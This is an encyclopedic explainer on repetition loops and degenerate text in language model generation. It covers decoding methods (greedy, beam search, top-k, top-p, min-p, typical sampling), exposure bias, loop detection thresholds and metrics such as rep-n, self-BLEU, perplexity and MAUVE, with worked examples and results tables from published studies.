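# Repetition loops and degenerate output in language model generation

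## How a language model writes when left running

Repetition loops and degenerate output are failures of text generation in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a repetition loop, a model keeps repeating the same word, line or paragraph, often until the surrounding software stops it. *Degeneration* is a broader term for the decline of generated text into repetition, blandness or incoherence. Researchers described the problem in detail around 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 was the best-known model of its kind, and open models released since then also show it. These failures all arise in a short procedure that runs once for each piece of text the model writes.

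### From context to token

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

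The *context* is all the tokens available to the model when it produces the next one. It includes the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the developer, and everything the model has written so far. The model uses the context to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

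Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding ten to all three would not change them. A gap of one always makes the higher token about 2.7 times as probable as the lower.

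*Temperature* is a setting that changes how much those gaps count. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that a token with logit z gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the most likely token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. At temperature 2, the gaps between the logits shrink, so the three tokens' probabilities move closer together.

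| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

The last column gives the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for three tokens gives 1.58 bits. Low entropy means that the probability is concentrated on one or a few tokens, but those tokens may still be wrong. A model deep in a loop, for example, typically has very low entropy.

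### Picking one token

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate step, *decoding*, uses these probabilities to pick one, and whoever runs the model can change the decoding method without changing the model.

The simplest method is to sample each token according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.24 comes up about 24 times in a hundred. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands on another. Most deployed systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling, which is called *truncation sampling*.

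*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next token, so the same model and prompt give the same text every time. Because it considers only one token at a time, it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the most probable next token has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although the pair beginning with B has probability 0.36.

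*Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, then keeps only the few with the highest total probability. With two partial texts, it would have found the better pair. Beam search suits translation, where the source sentence largely fixes what the output should be. It does badly at open-ended writing, as Aboulalaâ notes, because the most probable long text often has little content or is repetitive.

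After choosing a token, the software appends it to the context and runs the whole computation again. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example that opens with "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44 or "the" with 0.33. If "all" is added, "the" becomes the most likely next word, at 0.77. Each choice changes the probabilities for everything after it, and ordinary generation does not go back to revise earlier tokens.

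### How a text ends

The model ends a text by producing a special end-of-text token from its vocabulary. Software normally also sets a maximum length as a safety limit, and a text that reaches this limit is cut off before the model has ended it.

The decoding rule affects whether a text stops, because the end token competes with all the others. Greedy decoding stops only when the end token is the top candidate. If the end token always ranks second, the text never ends, however probable that token is. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that any rule which considers only the higher-ranked tokens can fail this way, even with a model that itself gives endless text a probability of zero.

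Welleck and colleagues also measured how often a model fails to end its text. They trained a small GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, then had it continue ten-token openings using greedy decoding. In 37.9% of cases it was still writing at the 500-token limit, while the real continuations rarely ran anywhere near that long. A test on simple recurrent networks, an older design, more clearly separates the effect of the model from that of the decoding rule. Sampling from the full distribution always reached an end within 1,500 tokens, but greedy decoding from the same networks failed to do so for about 12% of openings. Endless text isn't necessarily repetitive, though the endless examples that Welleck and colleagues print are.

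### The network and its training

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer is a neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers and adjusts these lists through a stack of layers. The final list at the last position yields the logits. Within each layer, components called *attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings in information from the relevant ones. Some heads have recognisable functions. Jurafsky and Martin describe heads that link a direct object to its verb, and others that link a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person. Heads can also support copying by raising the score of the token that followed the same words the last time they appeared. This helps keep a name consistent through a story, but it can also contribute to loops.

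How a model writes also depends on its training, and this report refers to three types of model. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. It continues a document and does not reliably answer a request. For example, when given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", one early GPT model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and usually then on people's preferences between responses. A *reasoning model* is trained further still, typically by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, and it writes a long *chain of thought* before it answers. The chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, so the context may contain thousands of tokens of the model's own writing before the answer begins.

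### Conditioning on its own mistakes

During basic training, the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it. If the prediction is poor, training adjusts the network and continues with the correct token in place. This method is usually called *teacher forcing* (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model writes, there is no correct token to substitute, so a bad choice stays in the context and affects later predictions. This mismatch between training and generation is called *exposure bias*. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that it makes errors accumulate and that this lowers the quality of the text.

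It is less clear how much damage one mistake does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) compares what a transformer writes after 100 tokens of real text, its own output, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. The model wrote fairly good continuations even from shuffled words. If errors simply piled up, those continuations should have been scrambled too.

Correctness seems to be more fragile than fluency. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, one per turn. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, which let them separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a long context. With a clean record, very large models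 such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of planted errors rose, even these models became less accurate at that turn. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It did not affect reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

An error inside a chain of thought differs from an error in an earlier turn because the model is still using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct chain and made the model continue from there. In about 28% of cases the model followed the error to a wrong answer. It openly corrected the error in 27%, and in the remaining 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A mistake in the context therefore makes further mistakes more likely, but recovery is common, and any account of loops has to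 explain why recovery from a loop is so much rarer.

### A loop, and the other failures

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, took 16,000 ordinary sentences, cut each to its first 50 characters, and had Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. Pythia is a family of open base models built for research, and this one has 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In 82% of cases the output fell into a repeating cycle. After a line offering a free download of a Justice League film, the model wrote:

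> Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download
>
> Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download
>
> …

The first of these lines is a sensible guess, because a web page that offers one film for download probably lists others, but the output starts to go wrong with the second.

A loop under greedy decoding keeps going because a line becomes more probable each time it recurs. Mahaut and Franzon saw the probability of the loop's tokens rise from cycle to cycle while the entropy fell. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, but this alone doesn't explain the loop. Each copy of the line makes the context longer, and the model has to rank the same tokens first in a context it has not had before.

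Other small base models behave similarly. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The repeating unit had a median length of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia, about the length of a sentence.

Figures like these overstate how much looping a user of a newer model would see, because few people use greedy decoding with chatbots. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested instruction-tuned models at their default settings. On prompts that asked for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its outputs. On prompts that asked for structured output, such as data records, where some repetition is normal, Qwen looped in 21% of its outputs and Llama in 16%.

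Text can also be poor without looping. Greedy decoding tends to produce bland writing, because choosing the most predictable token at every step gives the reader little that is new.

Incoherence has the opposite cause, which is the sampling of unlikely tokens. Each one has a tiny probability, but there are thousands of them, and Aboulalaâ puts their combined share at perhaps 3%. Over 500 tokens of plain sampling, that means about fifteen odd choices, each of which stays in the context and can pull the text off course. Raising the temperature makes such choices more common but doesn't always prevent loops. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that at temperature 2, long outputs from one sampling rule that strictly excludes unlikely tokens still ended in a loop 75% of the time. Top-p sampling, a more permissive rule, produced word salad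 at the same temperature, even in a version that always kept at least two candidate tokens.

In *fixation*, the model persists in one idea, plan or false belief despite evidence against it. This is harder to spot because the words keep changing, so a program that looks for repeated strings would miss it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts at a problem in the context of 11 models, across 8 reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts had errors similar in structure to the old ones. The effect persisted when the models had outside feedback, and even when they had correctly checked the earlier attempt themselves.

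## What counts as degenerate text and how it is measured

Only one kind of degenerate text has an exact definition. In the terms that Mahaut and Franzon use, a text enters a cycle of length n if, from some point T on, every token recurs n places later:

$$w_{t+n} = w_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

The text before T can be anything. In "Yesterday the cat sat . the cat sat . the cat sat .", the cycle starts at the second token and has length 4. Strictly, the definition applies to a text that never ends, but real outputs do end, so researchers can only check that the cycle holds up to the last token. Mahaut and Franzon stopped their models at 300 tokens, so they could not distinguish a loop that would have broken at token 301 from one that would have continued forever.

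The definition also misses near-repetition. A numbered list with "buy milk" on every line never enters a cycle, because the numbers keep changing. Near-repetition is common in chains of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a small reasoning model's work on a contest problem about sorting pairs of letters. The model spends a whole paragraph restating in slightly different words that each pair is in alphabetical order, and only later starts repeating text verbatim.

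Bland text may not repeat any phrase, but it draws on too few words. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a transformer predict each next token of held-out text. Its top predictions included about 11,600 different tokens, while the real text had 18,900. Incoherent text tends to draw on too many. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled from GPT-2 without truncation, and a news story about unicorns in the Andes turned into one about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". That passage would score highly on a measure that simply rewards variety.

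### Detecting loops

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any 30-token span appears in it at least 20 times. For instruction-tuned models, which write shorter answers, they require only 10 appearances. Chen and Wang look for a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least 5 times in a row, with the repeats totaling at least 60 tokens. Their software searches for spans of up to 400 tokens.

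Pipis and colleagues allow other text between the copies, so their 30-token rule can detect a model that restates a paragraph, adds a new sentence and then restates the paragraph again. Chen and Wang's rule would miss that, but it detects an unbroken loop much sooner. If the repeating unit is 5 tokens long, Chen and Wang's rule requires 12 copies, or 60 tokens, while the 30-token rule requires 25 copies, or 125 tokens. For a 100-token unit, the two rules require 500 and 1,930 tokens respectively. The slower rule suits Pipis and colleagues because they let reasoning models write up to 30,000 tokens, whereas Chen and Wang stopped theirs at 3,000.

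Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and both teams tested how much they matter. When Pipis and colleagues changed the span from 30 tokens to 20 or 40, their looping rates moved by at most four percentage points. Loosening the rule to a 10-token span that appears 10 times raised one model's rate from 30% to 84%. The researchers read the extra cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the expression (33/(2√14))y. Chen and Wang found 309 loops in 1,780 outputs with their loosest rule and 169 with their strictest. Readers therefore need to know the rule to interpret a looping rate, and rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

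### Counting repeated phrases

Other measures give a degree of repetition instead of a yes or no. Most of them count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different from one another, and rep-n is the remainder:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}, \qquad \text{rep-}n = 1 - \text{distinct-}n$$

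The text "the cat sat ." written three times has 12 tokens and so 11 bigrams (n-grams with n = 2), but only four different ones: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat ." and ". the". Rep-2 is therefore 1 − 4/11, or 0.64, and rep-4 is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. A hundred copies have 399 bigrams but still only four different ones, so rep-2 rises to 0.99.

Several variants are in use. *SAMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated text, also reports the share of sentences that duplicate an earlier one, which is two out of three in the three-copy example. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) multiplies distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 into a single diversity score. For the three copies, that gives 4/11 × 4/10 × 4/9, or about 0.06.

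The choice of n matters because single words recur often in good writing, while longer phrases recur far less. Welleck and colleagues found that 49% of the tokens in real text had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. In the same study, repeated n-grams made up 43% of a transformer's greedy continuations and 0.5% of human ones, a gap wide enough that even a crude count can separate badly looping text from ordinary prose.

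Intermediate rep-n scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.3 might come from a good essay that fell into a loop near the end, or from stock phrases scattered throughout. Scores also rise with length because common phrases have more chances to recur, so texts need to be trimmed to the same length before they are compared.

*Self-BLEU* measures repetition across a set of texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. It takes the geometric mean of the shares for several values of n, usually 1 to 4, and lowers the result if the text is too short. Self-BLEU treats each of N outputs in turn as the text and all the others as references, then averages:

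$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \ne i\}\big)$$

Self-BLEU compares every text in a set with every other, so a model that gives everyone the same bland reply gets a high score. But a hundred texts that each loop on a different sentence can score low, because they share few phrases with one another. Self-BLEU is also slow, and according to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), it becomes impractical with only a few hundred texts.

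In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested how well such scores match readers' judgments of diversity. They had models write sets of four sentences from a few given words, such as "couple", "dog" and "park", and had GPT-4o rate how diverse each set was. On a sample of 70 pairs of sets, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with human annotators on which set was more diverse 81% of the time. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU with n up to 3 agreed with GPT-4o on 48% of pairs, which is about chance, and distinct-4 agreed on 64%. The best scores agreed on about 81% and used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

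Self-BLEU did so badly mainly because the test included sentences with their words in random order. These sentences share few phrases, so self-BLEU rated them as the most diverse of all. On well-formed sentences alone, it agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time. The sets were also very short, so the results may not hold for pages of prose.

### Word frequencies and compression

The *Zipf coefficient* describes how a text spreads its use over common and rare words. If a researcher ranks the words of a large body of text from most to least frequent, the frequency f of the word at rank r roughly follows

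$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{s}}$$

where s is the coefficient. In ordinary language it is close to 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. A higher value means that the text leans more on its commonest words, which suggests blandness. A lower value suggests too many rare words.

The coefficient ignores word order, so shuffling a text leaves it unchanged. It can also mislead about loops. If a model repeats a sequence of ten different words forever, all ten are equally frequent and the coefficient is zero, which suggests too much variety. The coefficient is not much use alone, and *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) reports it alongside a repetition score, perplexity and MAUVE.

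The *compression ratio* is a text's size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to a recent copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. The calculation is fast and doesn't require choosing an n-gram length. Some papers invert the ratio. In *SPA* (2026), a paper on rewriting documents as training data, lower values mean more redundancy. The paper also compresses the sequence of parts of speech, which can reveal one sentence pattern filled with different words. It first cuts every text to exactly 100 words because length distorts the result.

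Compression has the same weakness as the phrase counts, since random words compress poorly and so look diverse. A valid table or legal contract can also compress very well and so look degenerate.

### Comparing output with human text

*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For N tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

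A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the model predicts each token of a loop with near certainty, perplexity falls towards 1. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text rather than the lowest possible.

Treating lower perplexity as better would rank text by GPT-2-large well above human writing. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), human web text had a perplexity of 18.9 when scored by a GPT-2 model, while text by GPT-2-large had a perplexity of 6.7.

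A text can also match the perplexity of human text and still be degenerate, because perplexity is an average. If half of a text is a loop whose tokens each have a probability of almost 1, and the other half is gibberish whose tokens each have a probability of 1/400, the whole text has a perplexity of about 20, close to that of the human web text.

*MAUVE* compares a large collection of generated texts with a large collection of human ones. A language model turns every text into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts all the embeddings into groups. This gives two distributions, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones, which record the share of texts in each group. MAUVE then compares both with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives a point with the coordinates

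$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R)}\right)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and c is a scaling constant. The first coordinate falls if the model writes kinds of text that people don't write. The second falls if the model leaves out kinds that people do write. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points, and it equals 1 when the two distributions are identical.

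A single area can't show which of the two problems a model has. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) propose separate scores for fidelity, meaning how close the generated texts are to the reference texts, and diversity, meaning how much of the reference texts' range they cover. A model that wrote one excellent paragraph a thousand times would score high on fidelity and low on diversity.

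MAUVE also depends heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings. Liu and colleagues took 500 human passages and damaged them in nine ways, such as duplicating sentences or inserting contradictions. As a control, they had a model paraphrase the same passages without changing the meaning. They also tested their own metric, CHORD, which compares the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter model after a prompt about coherence. The table gives some results for the heaviest damage. Each number is the metric's response in standard deviations of its normal variation between samples of human text, so it is best compared with the bottom row of the same column.

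| Change to the text | Perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE (GPT-2) | MAUVE (ELECTRA) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated sentences | 62.4 | 0.9 | 56.5 | 89.7 | 857 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.4 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 358 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 79.7 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 0.6 | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

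With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE scores changed as much for a harmless paraphrase as for a contradiction, and hardly changed when words were shuffled. Using embeddings from ELECTRA, another language model, made MAUVE sensitive to shuffled words, but it still didn't distinguish contradictions from paraphrases. Perplexity easily detected duplicated sentences but missed topic drift. Apart from CHORD, none of these measures is much use for finding fluent text that makes no sense.

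Liu and colleagues also compared the metrics with 3,240 human judgements of text from eight GPT-2 set-ups. The rank correlation with people's ratings of how much sense the text made was −0.19 for MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings, 0.93 for MAUVE with ELECTRA embeddings and 0.98 for CHORD. Eight set-ups is a small sample, but the gap between the two versions of MAUVE is large enough to take seriously.

Simple phrase counts agree fairly well with human ratings. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garcés Arias et al., 2025) examined 250 continuations that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with five decoding methods. The diversity score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with overall quality as rated by two people. MAUVE ranked top-p sampling last of the five methods, while the raters gave it the highest average. However, 50 texts per method is a poor test of MAUVE, which researchers often run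 on thousands. The human ratings also have limits. The raters were the paper's own authors, although they didn't know where each text came from, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with each other.

### Hard cases

Readers want repetition in some texts, such as songs. A song with four 30-word verses, each followed by the same 30-word refrain, has a rep-4 of about 0.34 even if nothing else repeats, far above the level of ordinary prose. Neither loop detector would flag the song, because the refrain appears only four times and never twice in a row.

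Loops are harder to identify in structured data. A JSON list of customer records repeats the same field names in every record. If the values change, there is no cycle, and Chen and Wang's rule normally doesn't flag the text. If the model writes the same customer again and again, the output is still valid JSON, so a format check won't catch the fault. An accurate log of a sensor that gave the same reading fifty times would look just like a loop. Chen and Wang address part of this problem by also counting how many different items the model produced out of the number requested.

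Mathematical proofs normally reuse long expressions, and the 30-token rule allows most of this reuse. A real failure may contain less exact repetition. In another example from Pipis and colleagues, a model repeatedly made the same mistake about the digits of a number, reached a contradiction and started again.

A measure based only on the output cannot distinguish degenerate repetition from repetition the user requested. Eight copies of a ten-token sentence would trigger Chen and Wang's detector even if the user had asked for eight copies. For prompts that request repetition, Chen and Wang checked whether the text appeared the required number of times.

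The hardest case is a conversation in which two chatbots keep saying goodbye in new words, so that "Goodbye, and take care" becomes "Farewell, and stay well". There is no cycle, and rep-4 can stay near zero. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that phrase counts would barely detect this kind of repetition. When they replaced two of the four sentences in each set with paraphrases of the other two, distinct-4 fell only from 93% to 91%, while a score based on the distance between each sentence's embedding and its nearest neighbour fell from 20 to 3.

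Embeddings are therefore better suited to finding reworded farewells, but turns can be close in meaning without being degenerate. A tutor and a pupil who spend an hour on fractions also stay on one subject. To tell the two conversations apart, someone has to judge whether the later turns add anything.

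## Why the most probable text is poor text

Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. A well-trained model therefore gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a scrambled one, and a sensible continuation a higher probability than an absurd one. Greedy decoding and beam search try to find the most probable text with little computation. That text would be the best if more probable text were always better.

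A model can rank most texts sensibly and still give the highest probability to a strange one. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Hugh Zhang and co-authors in which people judged the quality of generated text of a fixed length. Quality rose with the text's likelihood, meaning the probability the model gives it, up to a point and then fell. Researchers call this the *likelihood trap*.

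### A biased coin

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with all heads. About 97% of the time, 100 tosses give between 50 and 70 heads. A program that imitated the coin by choosing the most probable sequence would produce 100 heads every time.

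The *surprisal* of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. For this coin, a head has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and a tail 1.32, and the long-run average of 0.97 is the coin's entropy. Sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy form the *typical set*. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls in that set, but the most probable sequence is often outside it. Similarly, in text, the most predictable word may be the right guess more often than any other word, but a long passage of only such words would be very unusual.

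A long random sample nearly always lands in the typical set, so if a model matched human language exactly, plain sampling would produce human-like text. In practice it often produces nonsense, and Meister and colleagues suggest this is because models are imperfect copies of human language. A good decoding method therefore has to avoid both the texts the model ranks as most probable and those it ranks as least probable.

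### GPT-2 under different decoding methods

Holtzman and colleagues measured both problems. They gave GPT-2 Large openings of up to 40 tokens from web pages it had not seen in training, and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. The table shows some of the results.

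| Method | Perplexity | Ended in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% | |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
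| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

HUSE measures how well a classifier can tell human text from generated text when given the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text looks. A high score means the classifier does badly. Top-p scored highest, but only slightly above top-k with a large k. HUSE gives scores near zero to any method that rules tokens out completely, so Holtzman and colleagues blended a little of the full distribution into top-k and top-p before scoring them. The scores therefore describe slightly altered versions of both methods.

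Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, partly because its texts were shorter. When it kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt. When it kept 32, GPT-2's continuation of the story about unicorns in the Andes soon repeated "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over, separated by slashes.

GPT-2 gave the human text a much lower probability per token than the beam-search text, so even a more thorough search for probable text would not have produced text like the human continuations. The probability of the human text also varied more from word to word, with highly predictable words followed by words to which the model gave low probability.

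Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a lasting feature of language, because people generally avoid stating the obvious and so don't choose the most predictable word every time. If so, better training on next-token prediction would not make the most probable text good. They did not test this conjecture. Later evidence at least shows that the problem wasn't confined to models of GPT-2's size. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that greedy decoding still gave highly repetitive text with OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters.

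### When the best translation is empty

Machine translation gives a cleaner test, because researchers can sometimes find the most probable output exactly. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for it on 2,169 English sentences, using a model that translates into German. For each sentence, they first ran beam search to get one complete translation. They then explored all the alternatives, dropping any partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the best complete one so far. They could safely drop it because each added token can only lower a text's probability.

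| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

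An empty translation can be more probable than any other single translation, even when the model is very unlikely to stop at the first step. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The whole translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. If the probability of ending at once is just 0.001, the empty translation is 27 times as probable.

In translation, the most probable output is poor mostly because its length is wrong. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the one from beam search. This slower search was practical for about half of the test set, and on those sentences both methods scored 37.0. When exact search was restricted to the length of the human translation instead, it scored 37.9. So the most probable translation of the right length is a good one, at least for those sentences. Fixing the length isn't enough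 in open-ended writing, because a loop can be as long as the software allows.

The puzzle is why beam search works so well when it usually misses its target. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, answer that it is really aiming at something else. They show that greedy decoding, which is beam search with one partial text, gives the same result as an exact search for the text y that maximizes

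$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\right)^2$$

when λ is very large. Here x is the source sentence and u is the surprisal of a token at step t. The second term is a penalty for choosing tokens that are much more surprising than the best one available. Because the penalty squares the difference, one very surprising step costs more than many mildly surprising ones. Ending a translation at the first word is usually a very surprising step, so the penalty rules it out. A similar penalty on sets of texts gives beam search with several partial texts.

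Meister and colleagues connect this to a psychological theory that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. They tested several penalties on English-to-French translation. Without a penalty, the BLEU score fell from 36.4 with 5 partial texts to 14.7 with 500. With the penalties, it stayed close to 36.

The results support the penalty better than the theory. The penalties that most directly rewarded evenness did worst in the tests, possibly because they did not also discourage high surprisal. Evenness alone can't make text good, since the surprisal in a loop is very even and close to zero. Meister and colleagues point out that the theory compares ways of expressing the same content. It therefore fits translation better than storytelling.

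### Five ways to limit the choice

Truncation sampling avoids both the most and the least probable text by choosing each token at random from a limited set. The methods differ in how they choose the set. The software then scales up the probabilities of those tokens so that they add up to one, and samples from them.

*Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens, but no single k suits every context. After "The capital of France is", there may be only one sensible token, so k = 40 also keeps 39 poor ones. At the start of a story, there may be hundreds of sensible tokens, and k = 40 cuts most of them.

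*Top-p*, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. It keeps few tokens when those few have most of the probability, and many when the probability is spread more evenly.

*Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction, such as 0.1, of the most probable token's probability (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Turning Up the Heat*).

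Suppose a model is continuing "The cat slept on the", and its four most probable next tokens have invented probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05. Top-p with p = 0.9 adds tokens in that order until their total reaches at least 0.9, so it keeps all four, which sum to 0.91. Min-p with a ratio of 0.1 sets the cut-off at 0.07, a tenth of the highest probability, and keeps only the first two.

| Next token | Model's probability | After top-p (0.9) | After min-p (0.1) |
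|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.769 | 0.875 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.125 |
| bed | 0.06 | 0.066 | 0 |
| roof | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0 |
| moon | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| wet | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Min-p isn't always the stricter of the two. If the most probable token had a probability of only 0.05, the cut-off would fall to 0.005, and a hundred or more tokens might pass.

*Locally typical sampling* ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the next-token distribution, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level. This can exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 5.2 bits. The top token has a surprisal of 1.7 bits and the others 6.6, so the others are closer. If the chosen level is 0.2, the software samples from 20 of the less probable tokens and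 never picks the top one.

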